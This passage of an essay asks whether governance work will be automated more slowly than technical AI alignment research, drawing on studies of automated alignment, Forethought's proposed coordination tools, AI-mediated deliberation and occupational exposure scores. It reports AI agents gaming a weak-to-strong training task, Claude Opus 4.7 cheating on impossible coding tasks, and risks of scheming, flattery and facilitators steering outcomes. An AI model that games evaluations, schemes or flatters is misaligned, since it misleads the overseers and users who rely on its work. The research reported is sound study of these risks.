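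In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) tried to measure trainability across the US economy. They took 17,951 tasks from a standard database of occupations, excluded physical tasks, and had language models score the rest on eight qualities, such as how easily a computer can simulate the setting. Verification and task variability got the lowest scores. The models also rated "draft written correspondence" differently for a legal secretary, whose letters follow templates, than for a chief executive, whose letters can carry strategic stakes. So even a task's name can be too broad to show how trainable the work is. Three models ranked occupations very similarly, which suggests the scoring is consistent but doesn't prove that any of the rankings is right.

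### Scores, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, a single score measures success, as when developers reduce the rate at which a model cheats. In normal science, researchers ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data, and later experiments or mathematics can prove them wrong. Conceptual work has neither kind of check. People think about it, argue and come to a view, but they don't see the answer in time to check that view.

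Carlsmith's main examples of conceptual work are philosophy, futurism and "certain kinds of political debate". He also includes parts of alignment research, such as work on how AI might cause a catastrophe and overall arguments that a system is safe. He excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, though it was a great conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could test its predictions. By the same standard, a campaign that tries two slogans on a panel of voters is doing something close to normal science, while two analysts arguing over whether the testing bill would prevent a disaster are doing conceptual work.

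AI has already gone furthest where there is a score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weak model trains a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieves:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

Here $w$ is the weak model's performance, $s$ is the strong model's performance after the weak model has trained it, and $c$ is the performance the strong model could reach if trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

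Anthropic chose this problem because it has one objective measure of success, and says most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. The agents' best method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. The agents also looked for ways around the task. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, concludes that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

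In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score. It also beat 28 human safety researchers, though they had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their proposals. The fixes worked on tests Claude hadn't seen, which is stronger evidence than a high score alone, but Anthropic warns that such tests are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

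Carlsmith worries most about automating conceptual work, because people have a poor record of evaluating it, but he doesn't insist that its automation will come much later. In 2025 he already found AI better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and he noted that people can develop an argument without waiting for a laboratory. He also wants to use automated experiments to find better ways of judging arguments. Researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical papers and see whether AI helps people find them. They could also build a simulated civilisation, try policies in it and compare the results with what the debaters predicted. That would give policy debate something like a score, although a model that did well might only have learned how the simulation works.

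According to Africa, someone has to turn a vague worry into a precise question before any of this testing can start. He thinks this step delays most of the research programmes he looked at, and in March he expected AI to make people only about twice as productive at it over the following 18 months. Drafting a law involves a similar step. Everyone may agree that the testing bill should cover "dangerous" models, but a court needs a definition, and checking a definition for consistency won't show whether it covers the right models.

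### Errors that reviewers don't catch

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AI doing the research isn't trying to sabotage it. They are most concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because more human feedback won't fix those errors.

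One such task is deciding what an experiment implies about a model's behaviour in situations too dangerous to test. Another is combining many results into an overall estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose that scheming starts out as likely as not, and each paper would be twice as likely to come out as it did if the model were honest. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to one in 1,025. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a one in ten chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. Then the chance of scheming is

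$$0.1 \times \frac{1}{2} + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{1025} \approx 0.051$$

or about 5%, some 50 times higher, without a mistake in any single paper. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why AI's errors would be harder to catch:

- **Training for approval.** If developers train AI to produce research that human judges like, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones judges miss.
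- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is in a test. A reviewer may not look for a mistake that a person would be unlikely to make.
- **Arguments beyond human understanding.** A method for controlling AI much smarter than people may depend on reasoning that no reviewer can follow.
- **Shared blind spots.** Copies of a model have the same weights and training data, so they may all make the same mistake where a group of people would have disagreed.

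This argument is mostly about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues cite bad behaviour in current ones, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but they accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

Most of these reasons also apply to policy analysis. A model trained on readers' approval will learn to write briefs that readers find convincing, and five think tanks that use the same model may appear to confirm one another's conclusions. But hard-to-check work may still be automated, as with mediocre briefs, and Bowkis and colleagues fear that AI companies will hand over to AI research they can't evaluate. Verifiability is therefore a better guide to where AI's work will be reliable than to where people will still have jobs.

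Some tasks are hard to check because the check itself is dangerous. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the same institute, compares this with testing drugs. Giving a new drug to a patient is the most direct test, but it may kill the patient. A petri dish experiment is safe but may be a poor guide to how patients will respond. Someone training an AI to make money can move gradually from a virtual trading account to a real one and tolerate some losses. Alignment researchers can't release a superhuman system, see whether it causes a catastrophe and then correct it. Griffin thinks the prospects for automated alignment depend on finding tests that are both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

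By this standard, much political work is easier than alignment. If the testing bill fails in committee, its backers learn something and can try again next year, and a state can try out a reporting rule before the whole country adopts it. But waiting for a catastrophe is not a safe way to find out whether the finished law would prevent one. Decision-makers also have to rely on alignment research that, as a commenter on Griffin's note points out, governments and funders can't verify themselves. The commenter compares them with the US Army officers who had to trust physicists' calculations that an atomic bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

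### Ranking fields, then splitting them

The LessWrong ranking *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* scores ten fields on feedback quality and commercial incentive. Interpretability, the study of models' internals, gets 5 out of 5 for feedback and 4 for incentive. Technical governance gets 3 and 2, and field building, the work of starting new organisations and communities, gets 1 and 2. Agent foundations, the abstract theory of systems that pursue goals, comes last with 1 and 1. So the author expects some technical research to resist automation longer than technical governance.

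The author calls these guesses "pretty rough and hand-wavy". The score for technical governance also shows a problem with rating whole fields, since it may not fit any single task in the field. The author considers most of the field's feedback messy, but raised the score to 3 because a few parts, such as tracking computing hardware, have very clear feedback.

Splitting both fields by task gives a more useful picture:

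| | Checkable | Fuzzy |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Raising a model's score on a deception benchmark | Deciding whether a model is safe to release |
| Governance work | Finding terms that a bill uses but never defines | Deciding which concession will hold a coalition together |

If verifiability is what matters, AI should master the tasks on the left first, in both rows. A commenter on the ranking doubts that the order will matter for long. The commenter thinks today's models lack a general ability to explore open questions, and that once they have it, AI will master every safety field at about the same time. Bowkis and colleagues are sceptical that practice on checkable tasks will produce such an ability. They argue that models write well because people can judge writing and so give a reliable training signal, but that people can't give one for the hardest research judgements.

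Comparing fields could still make sense if governance had more fuzzy work. Suppose checkable tasks take up 80% of an engineer's time and 40% of a lobbyist's, and AI cuts the time for those tasks to almost nothing. The engineer then finishes the job about five times as fast, and the lobbyist about 1.7 times as fast. Premise 2 might hold as a claim about averages, but it would be poor advice for a senior researcher who spends most of the week deciding what to study.

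### When acceptance is part of the product

A defender of premise 2 can also object that the two fuzzy tasks in the table are hard for different reasons. A judgement that a model is safe to release is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. But if the trade association rejects a compromise on the testing bill, the compromise has failed, however fair the text is, because the job was to get the association to accept it. Wei's first condition for easy training is that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and the purpose of coalition-building is to create that agreement.

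Better ways of checking may therefore help less here than in research. A model could learn to predict which wording the association would accept by studying its past statements and deals. But if the association's members won't make a deal with a machine, the backers still need to send a person, even if the prediction is accurate.

Politics differs from research in needing people's consent, but this applies to less of governance than premise 2 requires. A model can look for undefined terms or estimate what the tests would cost without anyone's consent. Acceptance is also easy to observe, since a vote produces a clear result, though votes are slow and hard to repeat.

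## The case for using AI to speed up governance itself

A fourth position on premise 2 is that the pace of automation in governance is partly a choice, whereas most people who argue about the premise treat it as something to forecast. How soon AI can negotiate a deal, or check that someone is keeping one, depends on whether anyone collects the training data, builds the tools and gets institutions to use them. People worried about AI risk could do that work. If agreement is the bottleneck, as Segerie believes, speeding it up would bring safety measures into force sooner than further speeding up research would.

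Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) is the fullest statement of this view. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI, sorts the tools it wants into three groups. Epistemic tools, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems, would help people anticipate problems. Coordination tools would help rivals negotiate and verify agreements. Risk-targeted tools, such as automated alignment research and screening for pandemic pathogens, would each address a particular danger.

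Companies will build many of these tools anyway, and Forethought doubts that anyone could bring an important one forward by decades. It hopes to speed tools up by weeks or months, or perhaps years where there are few customers. That could still matter if it means a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses. The AI time horizons that METR measures double about every 3.6 months, so if a treaty-checking tool arrived six months late, the time horizon of the systems it was meant to restrain would roughly triple during the delay.

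### Four levers and a claim about careers

Forethought names four ways to get a tool into use sooner. For an AI negotiator, the first would be to collect records of real negotiations and build a benchmark that scores the results, in effect creating Wei's answer key for a task that lacks one. The second is to build scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and breaks its work into steps. The third is to persuade company leaders or governments to devote computing power to the tool, which will matter more as AI does more of the research. The fourth is to remove barriers to adoption, for example by designing a better interface or preparing an agency to use the tool.

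Forethought thinks around 30% of people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) should focus on such tools now, and that more than half might do so later. It expects that they would often achieve more this way than through direct technical work, because they would be directing much larger amounts of AI labour. It argues that people in political work end up "jostling for position around a small number of important levers", whereas toolmakers rarely get in one another's way and need nobody's permission. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that almost everyone will welcome a useful tool, whereas attempts to slow a technology down create opponents.

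The 30% is a judgement, not a calculated figure. The contrast with politics holds for building the tools, but much less for the third and fourth levers. A handful of people decide how an AI company allocates its computing power, and an enforcement agency has one director, so anyone who wants either of them to back a treaty-checking tool must compete with everyone else who wants their attention.

In the appendices, Forethought also considers whether the effort would be wasted, since companies might fill the same gap within a year or new models might make the work obsolete. It therefore favours tools with weak commercial demand and investments that outlast any one model, such as good datasets. It accepts that automating safety research could speed up AI progress in general, and would count that as a drawback. It worries less about negotiation tools because they have little to do with AI progress.

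### Tools for checking claims and looking ahead

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces a series describing products someone could build in these categories. The collective epistemics sketches in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) include context notes across the whole internet, a tool that flags misleading rhetoric or misused citations, and a tracker of how often public figures' predictions come true. A committee staffer could run a company's submission opposing the testing bill through the flagging tool to see which cited studies don't support the company's claims.

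Forethought's cost estimates show where such tools make sense. A reader gets through about 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each. If checking a sentence takes five calls to a model and each call uses 1,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process), then an hour's reading uses

$$30 \times 20 \times 5 \times 1{,}000 = 3{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

That cost at least a dollar and possibly hundreds at late-2025 prices, depending on the model, which is too much for casual reading but trivial for a document that will decide a vote.

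Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) covers strategic awareness, which includes automated forecasting, analysis of public information about what powerful actors are doing, and scenario planning. In the scenario planner, a user describes a situation and a proposed action, such as passing the testing bill. The system identifies the main actors and has models play them. Another model determines what each move leads to. After hundreds of runs, the system reports which outcomes were common and where a small change made a large difference.

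The forecasting tool should improve faster than the scenario planner. Developers can train it on how forecasts turned out, and Forethought already rates current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and a biased game master would distort every run. One reader of Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, who had experience of scenario planning, said the main benefit often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future. Officials who received four finished scenarios from a computer would lose that benefit, and the scenarios would leave out anything the officials knew but hadn't written down.

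### How an AI negotiator would work

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes automated negotiation in which each side has an AI delegate and a neutral AI mediator goes between them. For the testing bill, the backers' delegate would read the drafts and earlier correspondence, then ask the backers what they could give up. The trade association's delegate would do the same for its members. The mediator would hear both positions in confidence, search for deals both sides would like, and send proposals back through the delegates. People would step in when a delegate was unsure about something important, and they would accept or refuse the final proposal.

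Suppose the backers would exempt start-ups with up to $50 million in annual revenue, and the association would drop its opposition for any threshold of at least $30 million. A mediator that splits the difference proposes $40 million, and neither side has to reveal its limit to the other. But if the association claims to need $44 million, the midpoint moves to $47 million in its favour. If the backers also bluff and claim a limit of $36 million, the mediator finds no overlap and the talks fail, even though any figure between $30 million and $50 million would have suited both sides. Forethought concedes that, according to impossibility theorems, no mediator can remove every incentive to bluff unless the parties give up many good deals. It would settle for a mediator that makes lying rarely worthwhile.

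A researcher interviewed in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, from ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, calls negotiation by AI agents "now surprisingly feasible" and says that agents can negotiate, implement and enforce an agreement. The researcher expects commercial uses, such as automated supply chains. Forethought is more cautious about high-stakes negotiations, saying that the necessary security doesn't exist yet and that nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI delegate serves its client's real interests instead of flattering the client. It suggests starting with low-stakes disputes, such as those over the office thermostat.

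### How an AI treaty inspector would work

Some agreements fail because neither side can check on the other without seeing its secrets. Two governments might both want to cap the size of AI training runs, yet refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. A human inspector can't forget what was on the screens. Forethought's sketch of a confidential AI auditor would apply to the cap roughly as follows:

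1. The two governments hire the same auditor and agree on its questions, such as whether any run in the past year exceeded the cap.
2. The first government opens its records, perhaps including electricity bills and logs of computing jobs. The auditor asks for anything that seems to be missing.
3. The auditor sets out rival explanations of the records, including a hidden run, and looks for evidence that would separate them.
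4. It writes a report that answers the questions and states how far it trusts the access it had. Both governments receive the report.
5. The auditor's operators delete the records, and the process repeats with the second government's data.

The first government might show the auditor convincing fake records. Forethought proposes building prototypes that only distinguish real sets of records from counterfeits, and measuring how often they succeed. It considers this one of the hardest of its proposed tools because useful versions must be very reliable. It would start with financial or legal audits.

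The governments would also have to trust the auditor. *LLMs as trusted mediators* proposes a protocol that would let AI companies discuss joint safety measures without revealing how advanced their systems are. Each company sends an encrypted message to a model, and the hardware proves cryptographically that the agreed code is running. The essay argues that this removes the need to trust any person or organisation. But the proof only shows which code ran. The model could still have an undiscovered bias, and a company could still lie in its message. ARIA's *Scaling Trust programme thesis* commits British public money to research on secure coordination between AI agents, with multi-million-pound prizes for the best teams, so the next few years should show how much of this is practical.

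### The Habermas Machine

The best evidence that AI can help people agree comes from Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. In a typical round, five participants each wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The machine drafted group statements, the participants ranked them, and everyone wrote a criticism of the winner. The machine then produced revised statements for another vote. A round took about 15 minutes.

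The machine chooses its drafts by simulating an election. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay about the system, explains that one language model writes a set of candidate statements, perhaps 32. A second model reads each participant's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates, and a ranked-choice voting rule picks the winner. This simulated election contributed more to people's endorsement than any other part of the system. It could also be unfair to people who write in non-standard English, because the second model may misread them.

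Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. They trained one member of each group to mediate and paid that person a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The margin is modest, the human mediators weren't professionals, and this comparison had no round of criticism and revision. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105 for the humans', but people endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length.

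Opinions moved too. The researchers scored each group's agreement as

$$A = |p_{\text{agree}} - p_{\text{disagree}}|$$

where the two terms are the percentages of members on each side of a question. A group split three to two scores 20, and a group split four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average, which is roughly what would happen if one person changed sides in every fifth group. In groups that only read one another's opinions, agreement didn't change.

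An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having any mediator, whether human or AI, who hears each person privately. The AI's advantage would then be speed, since it takes seconds where people took several minutes, and availability, since most groups have no mediator.

In a final trial, which came closer to real politics, 200 people chosen to represent the British population met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine divisive questions. On five of them, opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. For example, support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

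Critics mostly accept the numbers but dispute the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted deliberation steered toward consensus as its goal. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy built into the machine, including the choice of what to optimise and how to count votes. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls for AI to support the relationships between participants. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a settled disagreement, but they agree that private mediation loses body language and the chance to get to know people. They add that the machine can't check facts.

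A bigger limitation for the testing bill is that the participants had no power and nobody to answer to. A union negotiator who likes the group statement still has to defend it to the members. (Whether people should regard a mediated decision as legitimate is a separate question.)

### What later experiments found

Follow-up studies with live discussion have given mixed results. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups that each had to choose a city for a sporting event, with the relevant facts scattered among the members. A GPT-4o facilitator got members to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the decisions.

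*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a similar task. Groups of three had to pick the best of three job candidates when each member's information pointed to a different one. A GPT-5 facilitator, which wasn't given the right answer, followed the chat and intervened to summarise, prompt quiet members or argue against an early favourite. With the facilitator, 52 of 92 groups (56.5%) chose correctly, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without it. The newer model, the smaller groups and the better-timed interventions could each explain why this experiment worked and Alsobay's didn't.

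Part of the gain may also come from members agreeing more often, since a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous. Even the groups that shared most, those whose facilitator addressed everyone together, revealed on average only 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate.

Both tasks had a right answer that everyone wanted to find. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, a Google DeepMind follow-up by Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), used a task with no such answer. In groups of three, 879 people divided real donations among charities after five-minute chats. AI facilitation didn't significantly increase consensus, yet participants preferred it. They said it was more inclusive, although the transcripts showed no more equal participation. The facilitators also shifted some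 charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions. This combination would be worrying for a real budget or treaty, because whoever supplies the facilitator could influence the result while the participants felt well served.

AI may do better at preparing people for a discussion than at running it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) studied 1,173 Americans, some of whom thought through their views with a chatbot before meeting in small groups. Discussions among those who used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of quality than discussions among people who did no such preparation, and 0.27 higher than those among people who reflected alone. The effect was largest in groups that disagreed.

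All these systems still need people to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) tries to remove that limitation by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Curto (2026), in *KITA AI*, goes further and has AI agents play the affected groups, then gives policymakers the reasons behind each position and reports disagreement instead of forcing a consensus. That could speed up the analysis for the testing bill, but simulated union members can't commit a union to anything and may not argue as its real members would. Veri (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz wirkt vernünftig. Aber denkt sie wie wir?*, describes a comparison of 60 language models with 190 citizens who had taken part in real deliberations, and warns that a plausible answer doesn't guarantee good reasoning.

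### Attempts to automate strategy research

Forethought's programme would also cover its own kind of work, deciding what the world should do about advanced AI. Little has come of this so far. The *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), is one of the more concrete plans. CLR studies ways for AI systems to bargain that would leave every party at least as well off as it would otherwise be. It wants to build benchmarks and workflows for doing this research with AI, and to test where current models reason badly about the subject. These preparations for automation closely follow Forethought's first lever.

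Forethought tried AI assistance at various points while writing its sketches, but people still wrote and reviewed them. It also reports that several projects from a 2025 fellowship on such tools are continuing, and that distrust of the models may still hold back some applications. So far, then, AI has produced forecasts and policy papers much more readily than strategies that anyone has adopted. That fits Carlsmith's account of conceptual work, in which researchers have no early result to check against.

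### Cliques, lock-in and unused tools

The most serious objection is that coordination tools work for anyone. Companies could use confidential negotiation to fix prices, and a small group could use it to plan a coup. Forethought itself raises this danger and notes that small cliques already recognise and act on their shared interests more easily than the public does. The tools may also work better for users who can afford more computing power, which would favour the rich.

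Forethought argues that someone will build these tools anyway, so careful people should influence which versions come first and who gets them. It prefers transparent facilitation and widely available tools to secret ones. This argument works for facilitation, where openness has few drawbacks, but it is weaker for the treaty inspector, whose purpose is to keep secrets. Forethought calls the overall balance of harms and benefits an open question.

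Better commitments can also lock in mistakes. A treaty that AI enforces automatically would be hard to escape if its cap turned out to be wrong, and the ability to make binding threats could start a race to extort. Forethought's partial answer is a tool that reads a draft charter or treaty, predicts how people will exploit it and suggests safer wording, but the same tool would help anyone looking for a loophole. An expiry date or a right of appeal to humans is a simpler protection, but it weakens the binding commitment the parties wanted.

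Finally, institutions may ignore the tools. *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* (Leighninger, 2026) reviews three decades of citizens' assemblies and similar exercises and finds that technically excellent ones often produce recommendations that "quietly go nowhere", while more modest ones sometimes change policy. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation well. Forethought proposes finding an internal champion, someone in the organisation who gains from the tool and will stake their reputation on it, and starting with pilots that build a track record.

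A London borough has tried roughly this. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a €1 million trial by the think tank and its partners, which combines mass online participation with deliberation by a smaller representative group. More than 1,200 Camden residents took part in the first phase, on care for adults who need support. The council was a partner from the start, and its cabinet member for health put the findings forward, as Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) records. Most such exercises get less official support. Even so, the online conversation ran from September 2025 to March 2026, and the findings were not due before the cabinet until July, a wait of nearly four months that faster facilitation would not have shortened.

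## What studies of occupations say about policy and political jobs

Economists and AI companies have scored most American occupations for exposure to AI, meaning roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up substantially. The scores allow a rough test of premise 2, and they don't show that governance work is less exposed than technical research. Jobs resembling policy analysis score about as high as jobs resembling research, and sometimes higher. People with formal authority score high on some measures and low on others, and lobbyists have no separate score. The scores are not forecasts of job losses, and most of them describe AI from 2024 or earlier.

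### Rating tasks

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, introduced the best-known scheme. They used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists 19,265 tasks across about 1,000 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model would let an average worker finish a task in half the time or less, with no loss of quality. They chose among three labels:

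- E0 means that the model saves too little time or makes the result worse.
- E1 means that a chat window is enough to halve the time.
- E2 means that the model alone isn't enough, but software built around it would be.

An occupation's low score is the share of its tasks labeled E1. The middle score adds E2 tasks at half weight, because someone still has to pay for the software, and the high score adds them at full weight. Raters had to imagine a model that had no information about the past year and could take in only 2,000 words, so summarizing a long document counted as E2. Ordinary chatbots now do much of what once needed extra software, so the high score is probably the most useful of the three today.

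Suppose a legislative analyst has ten tasks, all related to the testing bill. Three are E1: summarising a short memo, drafting a plain-language explanation and proofreading an amendment. Five are E2 because they involve long documents or recent facts: condensing a 200-page submission, searching for conflicting statutes, comparing other states' bills, tracking amendments and finding out what outside testers charge. The other two, briefing the committee chair in person and taking members around a testing laboratory, are E0. The low score is 30%, the middle score is 30% + 0.5 × 50% = 55%, and the high score is 80%.

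A lobbyist for the bill might have two E1 tasks (writing letters and talking points), three E2 tasks (researching legislators' records, following amendments and preparing disclosure reports) and five E0 tasks (all meeting people). A machine-learning researcher might have four E1 tasks, mostly writing and fixing code, and four E2 tasks, such as searching recent papers and long logs. The researcher's two E0 tasks are choosing the next question and training a new colleague in person.

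| Invented job | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative analyst | 30% | 55% | 80% |
| Lobbyist | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Machine-learning researcher | 40% | 60% | 80% |

The lobbyist seems much safer than the other two because Eloundou and colleagues told raters to give E0 to any task that needs a high degree of human interaction. The low scores for such work therefore reflect an assumption that personal contact resists AI, and can't be evidence that it does.

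The sample labels in the instructions also complicate the comparison. In one sample, negotiating purchases or contracts is labeled E2 on the grounds that each side could describe its position to a model, although many people would have to agree to work that way. If two of the lobbyist's five meetings are negotiations, the high score rises from 50% to 70%. In another, a computer research scientist's task of applying theory to create new technology is labeled E1. If that label also applies to choosing the next question, the researcher's high score rises to 90%.

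Eloundou and colleagues noticed that both the human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating meetings, negotiations, and tasks where rules or customs call for human judgement. Those tasks make up much of governance work. Across all tasks, the human and GPT-4 ratings of direct exposure correlated at only about 0.22, though agreement was better on the middle and high scores.

The human raters gave public relations specialists a low score of 66.7% and a middle score of 80.6%, which imply a high score of about 94%. They gave mathematicians a high score of 100%. GPT-4 gave 100% to climate change policy analysts, probably the study's closest match to AI policy analysts. But it gave 100% to 86 occupations, so we can't use this score to tell which of them AI will take over first.

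### Scores for the nearest real jobs

Another approach starts from abilities instead of tasks. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, asked survey respondents how closely AI applications relate to 52 human abilities, such as oral expression and inductive reasoning. For the 2023 version they counted only language modelling. An occupation's score is a weighted average,

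$$\frac{\sum_j A_j L_j I_j}{\sum_j L_j I_j}$$

where $A_j$ is how closely language modelling relates to ability $j$, and $L_j$ and $I_j$ are how prevalent and how important that ability is in the job. The scores have no natural unit, so the ranking is what matters. Telemarketers come first.

Talking and listening raise a job's score under Felten's method, so it ranks mediators 16th and judges 17th, well above programmers. Eloundou and colleagues' rule about human interaction lowers the score of such jobs. A lobbyist would probably rank high under Felten's method too. Neither method measures whether the people lobbyists meet would accept AI instead of a lobbyist, and that determines whether the high rank or a low task score is the better guide to automation.

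Later studies look at what people actually use AI for. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analysed 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. A language model identified what each user was trying to do and what Copilot did in response, and matched both to a list of 332 work activities. An occupation's score then adds up its activities:

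$$\sum_j \mathbf{1}[f_j \ge 0.0005]\; c_j\, s_j\, w_j$$

Here $f_j$ is activity $j$'s share of all use. The first term is one if that share is at least 0.05%, and zero otherwise. The other terms are the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task ($c_j$), the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity ($s_j$), and the activity's importance to the occupation ($w_j$). If an activity that meets the threshold accounts for a fifth of a job, and $c_j$ is 90% and $s_j$ is 60%, it adds 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.108. The published figure averages one score based on users' goals and another based on Copilot's actions.

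The two studies give these scores for the occupations closest to governance and technical research. A group name in brackets means the figure is an average for that group.

| Occupation | Felten and colleagues (rank) | Tomlinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Political scientists | 1.687 (14th) | 0.391 |
| Public relations specialists | 1.518 (34th) | 0.365 |
| Lawyers | 1.454 (50th) | 0.17 (lawyers, judges and related workers) |
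| Mathematicians | 1.166 (140th) | 0.386 |
| Computer and information research scientists | 0.968 (191st) | 0.29 (computer occupations) |
| Compliance officers | 0.572 (272nd) | 0.24 (business operations specialists) |

Political scientists score higher than both research occupations on both measures, though only negligibly higher than mathematicians in the Copilot data. In that study's original 2025 ranking, which ACS, Australia's computing society, reproduced, political scientists were 15th and mathematicians 17th. A revision moved them to ninth and tenth. Legal work scores high on one measure and low on the other. Compliance may be the only part of governance that looks less exposed than research on both measures, but nobody in the debate calls it the safe choice.

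The Copilot data fit Todd's guess that senior governance posts will last longer than jobs writing briefs. Public relations specialists score 0.365, while the group that includes their managers averages 0.18 and top executives average 0.11. But a low score may mean only that few people thought to ask a free chatbot for that kind of help. Tomlinson and colleagues left activities such as hiring, negotiation and guiding subordinates out of their comparison of user feedback because these were so rare in the conversations users rated.

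The age of the data matters more for research. In 2024, Copilot did best at communicating and writing and worse at analysing data. It completed about 90% of the tasks relevant to public relations specialists and 74% of those relevant to mathematicians. Since then, AI has improved fastest in programming and mathematics, so a repeat of the study today could well show mathematicians to be clearly more exposed to AI than political scientists.

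### Other companies' measures

Anthropic has its own usage measure, built from the kind of data behind its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) describes the method in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. Anthropic matches conversations with Claude, and requests from other software, to the tasks in each occupation. It counts only work-related use and gives more weight to automation than to augmentation. It also counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as one that AI could speed up. If they rated a task E0 because it involves meeting people, Anthropic's measure would exclude it even if people had since started using Claude for it.

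Each company's results also depend on what its customers use the product for. Tomlinson and colleagues note that people use Claude disproportionately for coding and mathematics, and ChatGPT more for writing. Claude's records will therefore tend to make research look more exposed, while ChatGPT's will tend to make policy analysis look more exposed.

OpenAI's GDPval tests AI models on tasks based on paid work. Tomlinson and colleagues think such benchmarks measure success more thoroughly than their own study does, but warn that hand-made tasks may not represent what people use AI for. They also cite a review by Wang and colleagues, who argue that these benchmarks lean toward software development. As a result, there is better evidence about how well AI does technical researchers' work than about how well it does lobbyists' work.

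Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all sell the systems they are measuring. Microsoft employed everyone who wrote the Copilot study, and *GPTs are GPTs* had four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI. A company gains if its product looks useful in many jobs, although it may also want to avoid looking like a cause of layoffs. These interests probably affect the overall level of the scores more than whether political scientists rank above mathematicians. That level is unreliable anyway because it depends strongly on where Tomlinson and colleagues set the 0.05% threshold, as they say themselves.

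BLS combined five measures into four categories of relative exposure. The measures include *GPTs are GPTs*, the Microsoft and Anthropic measures, and an older version of Felten's scores that covers ten AI applications instead of language modelling alone. Three of the five estimate what AI could do, and they are based on AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier. Cohere (2026), an AI company, observed in June that policy discussions still rely on the *GPTs are GPTs* scores and pay little attention to later improvements in method.

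### Legislators and lobbyists

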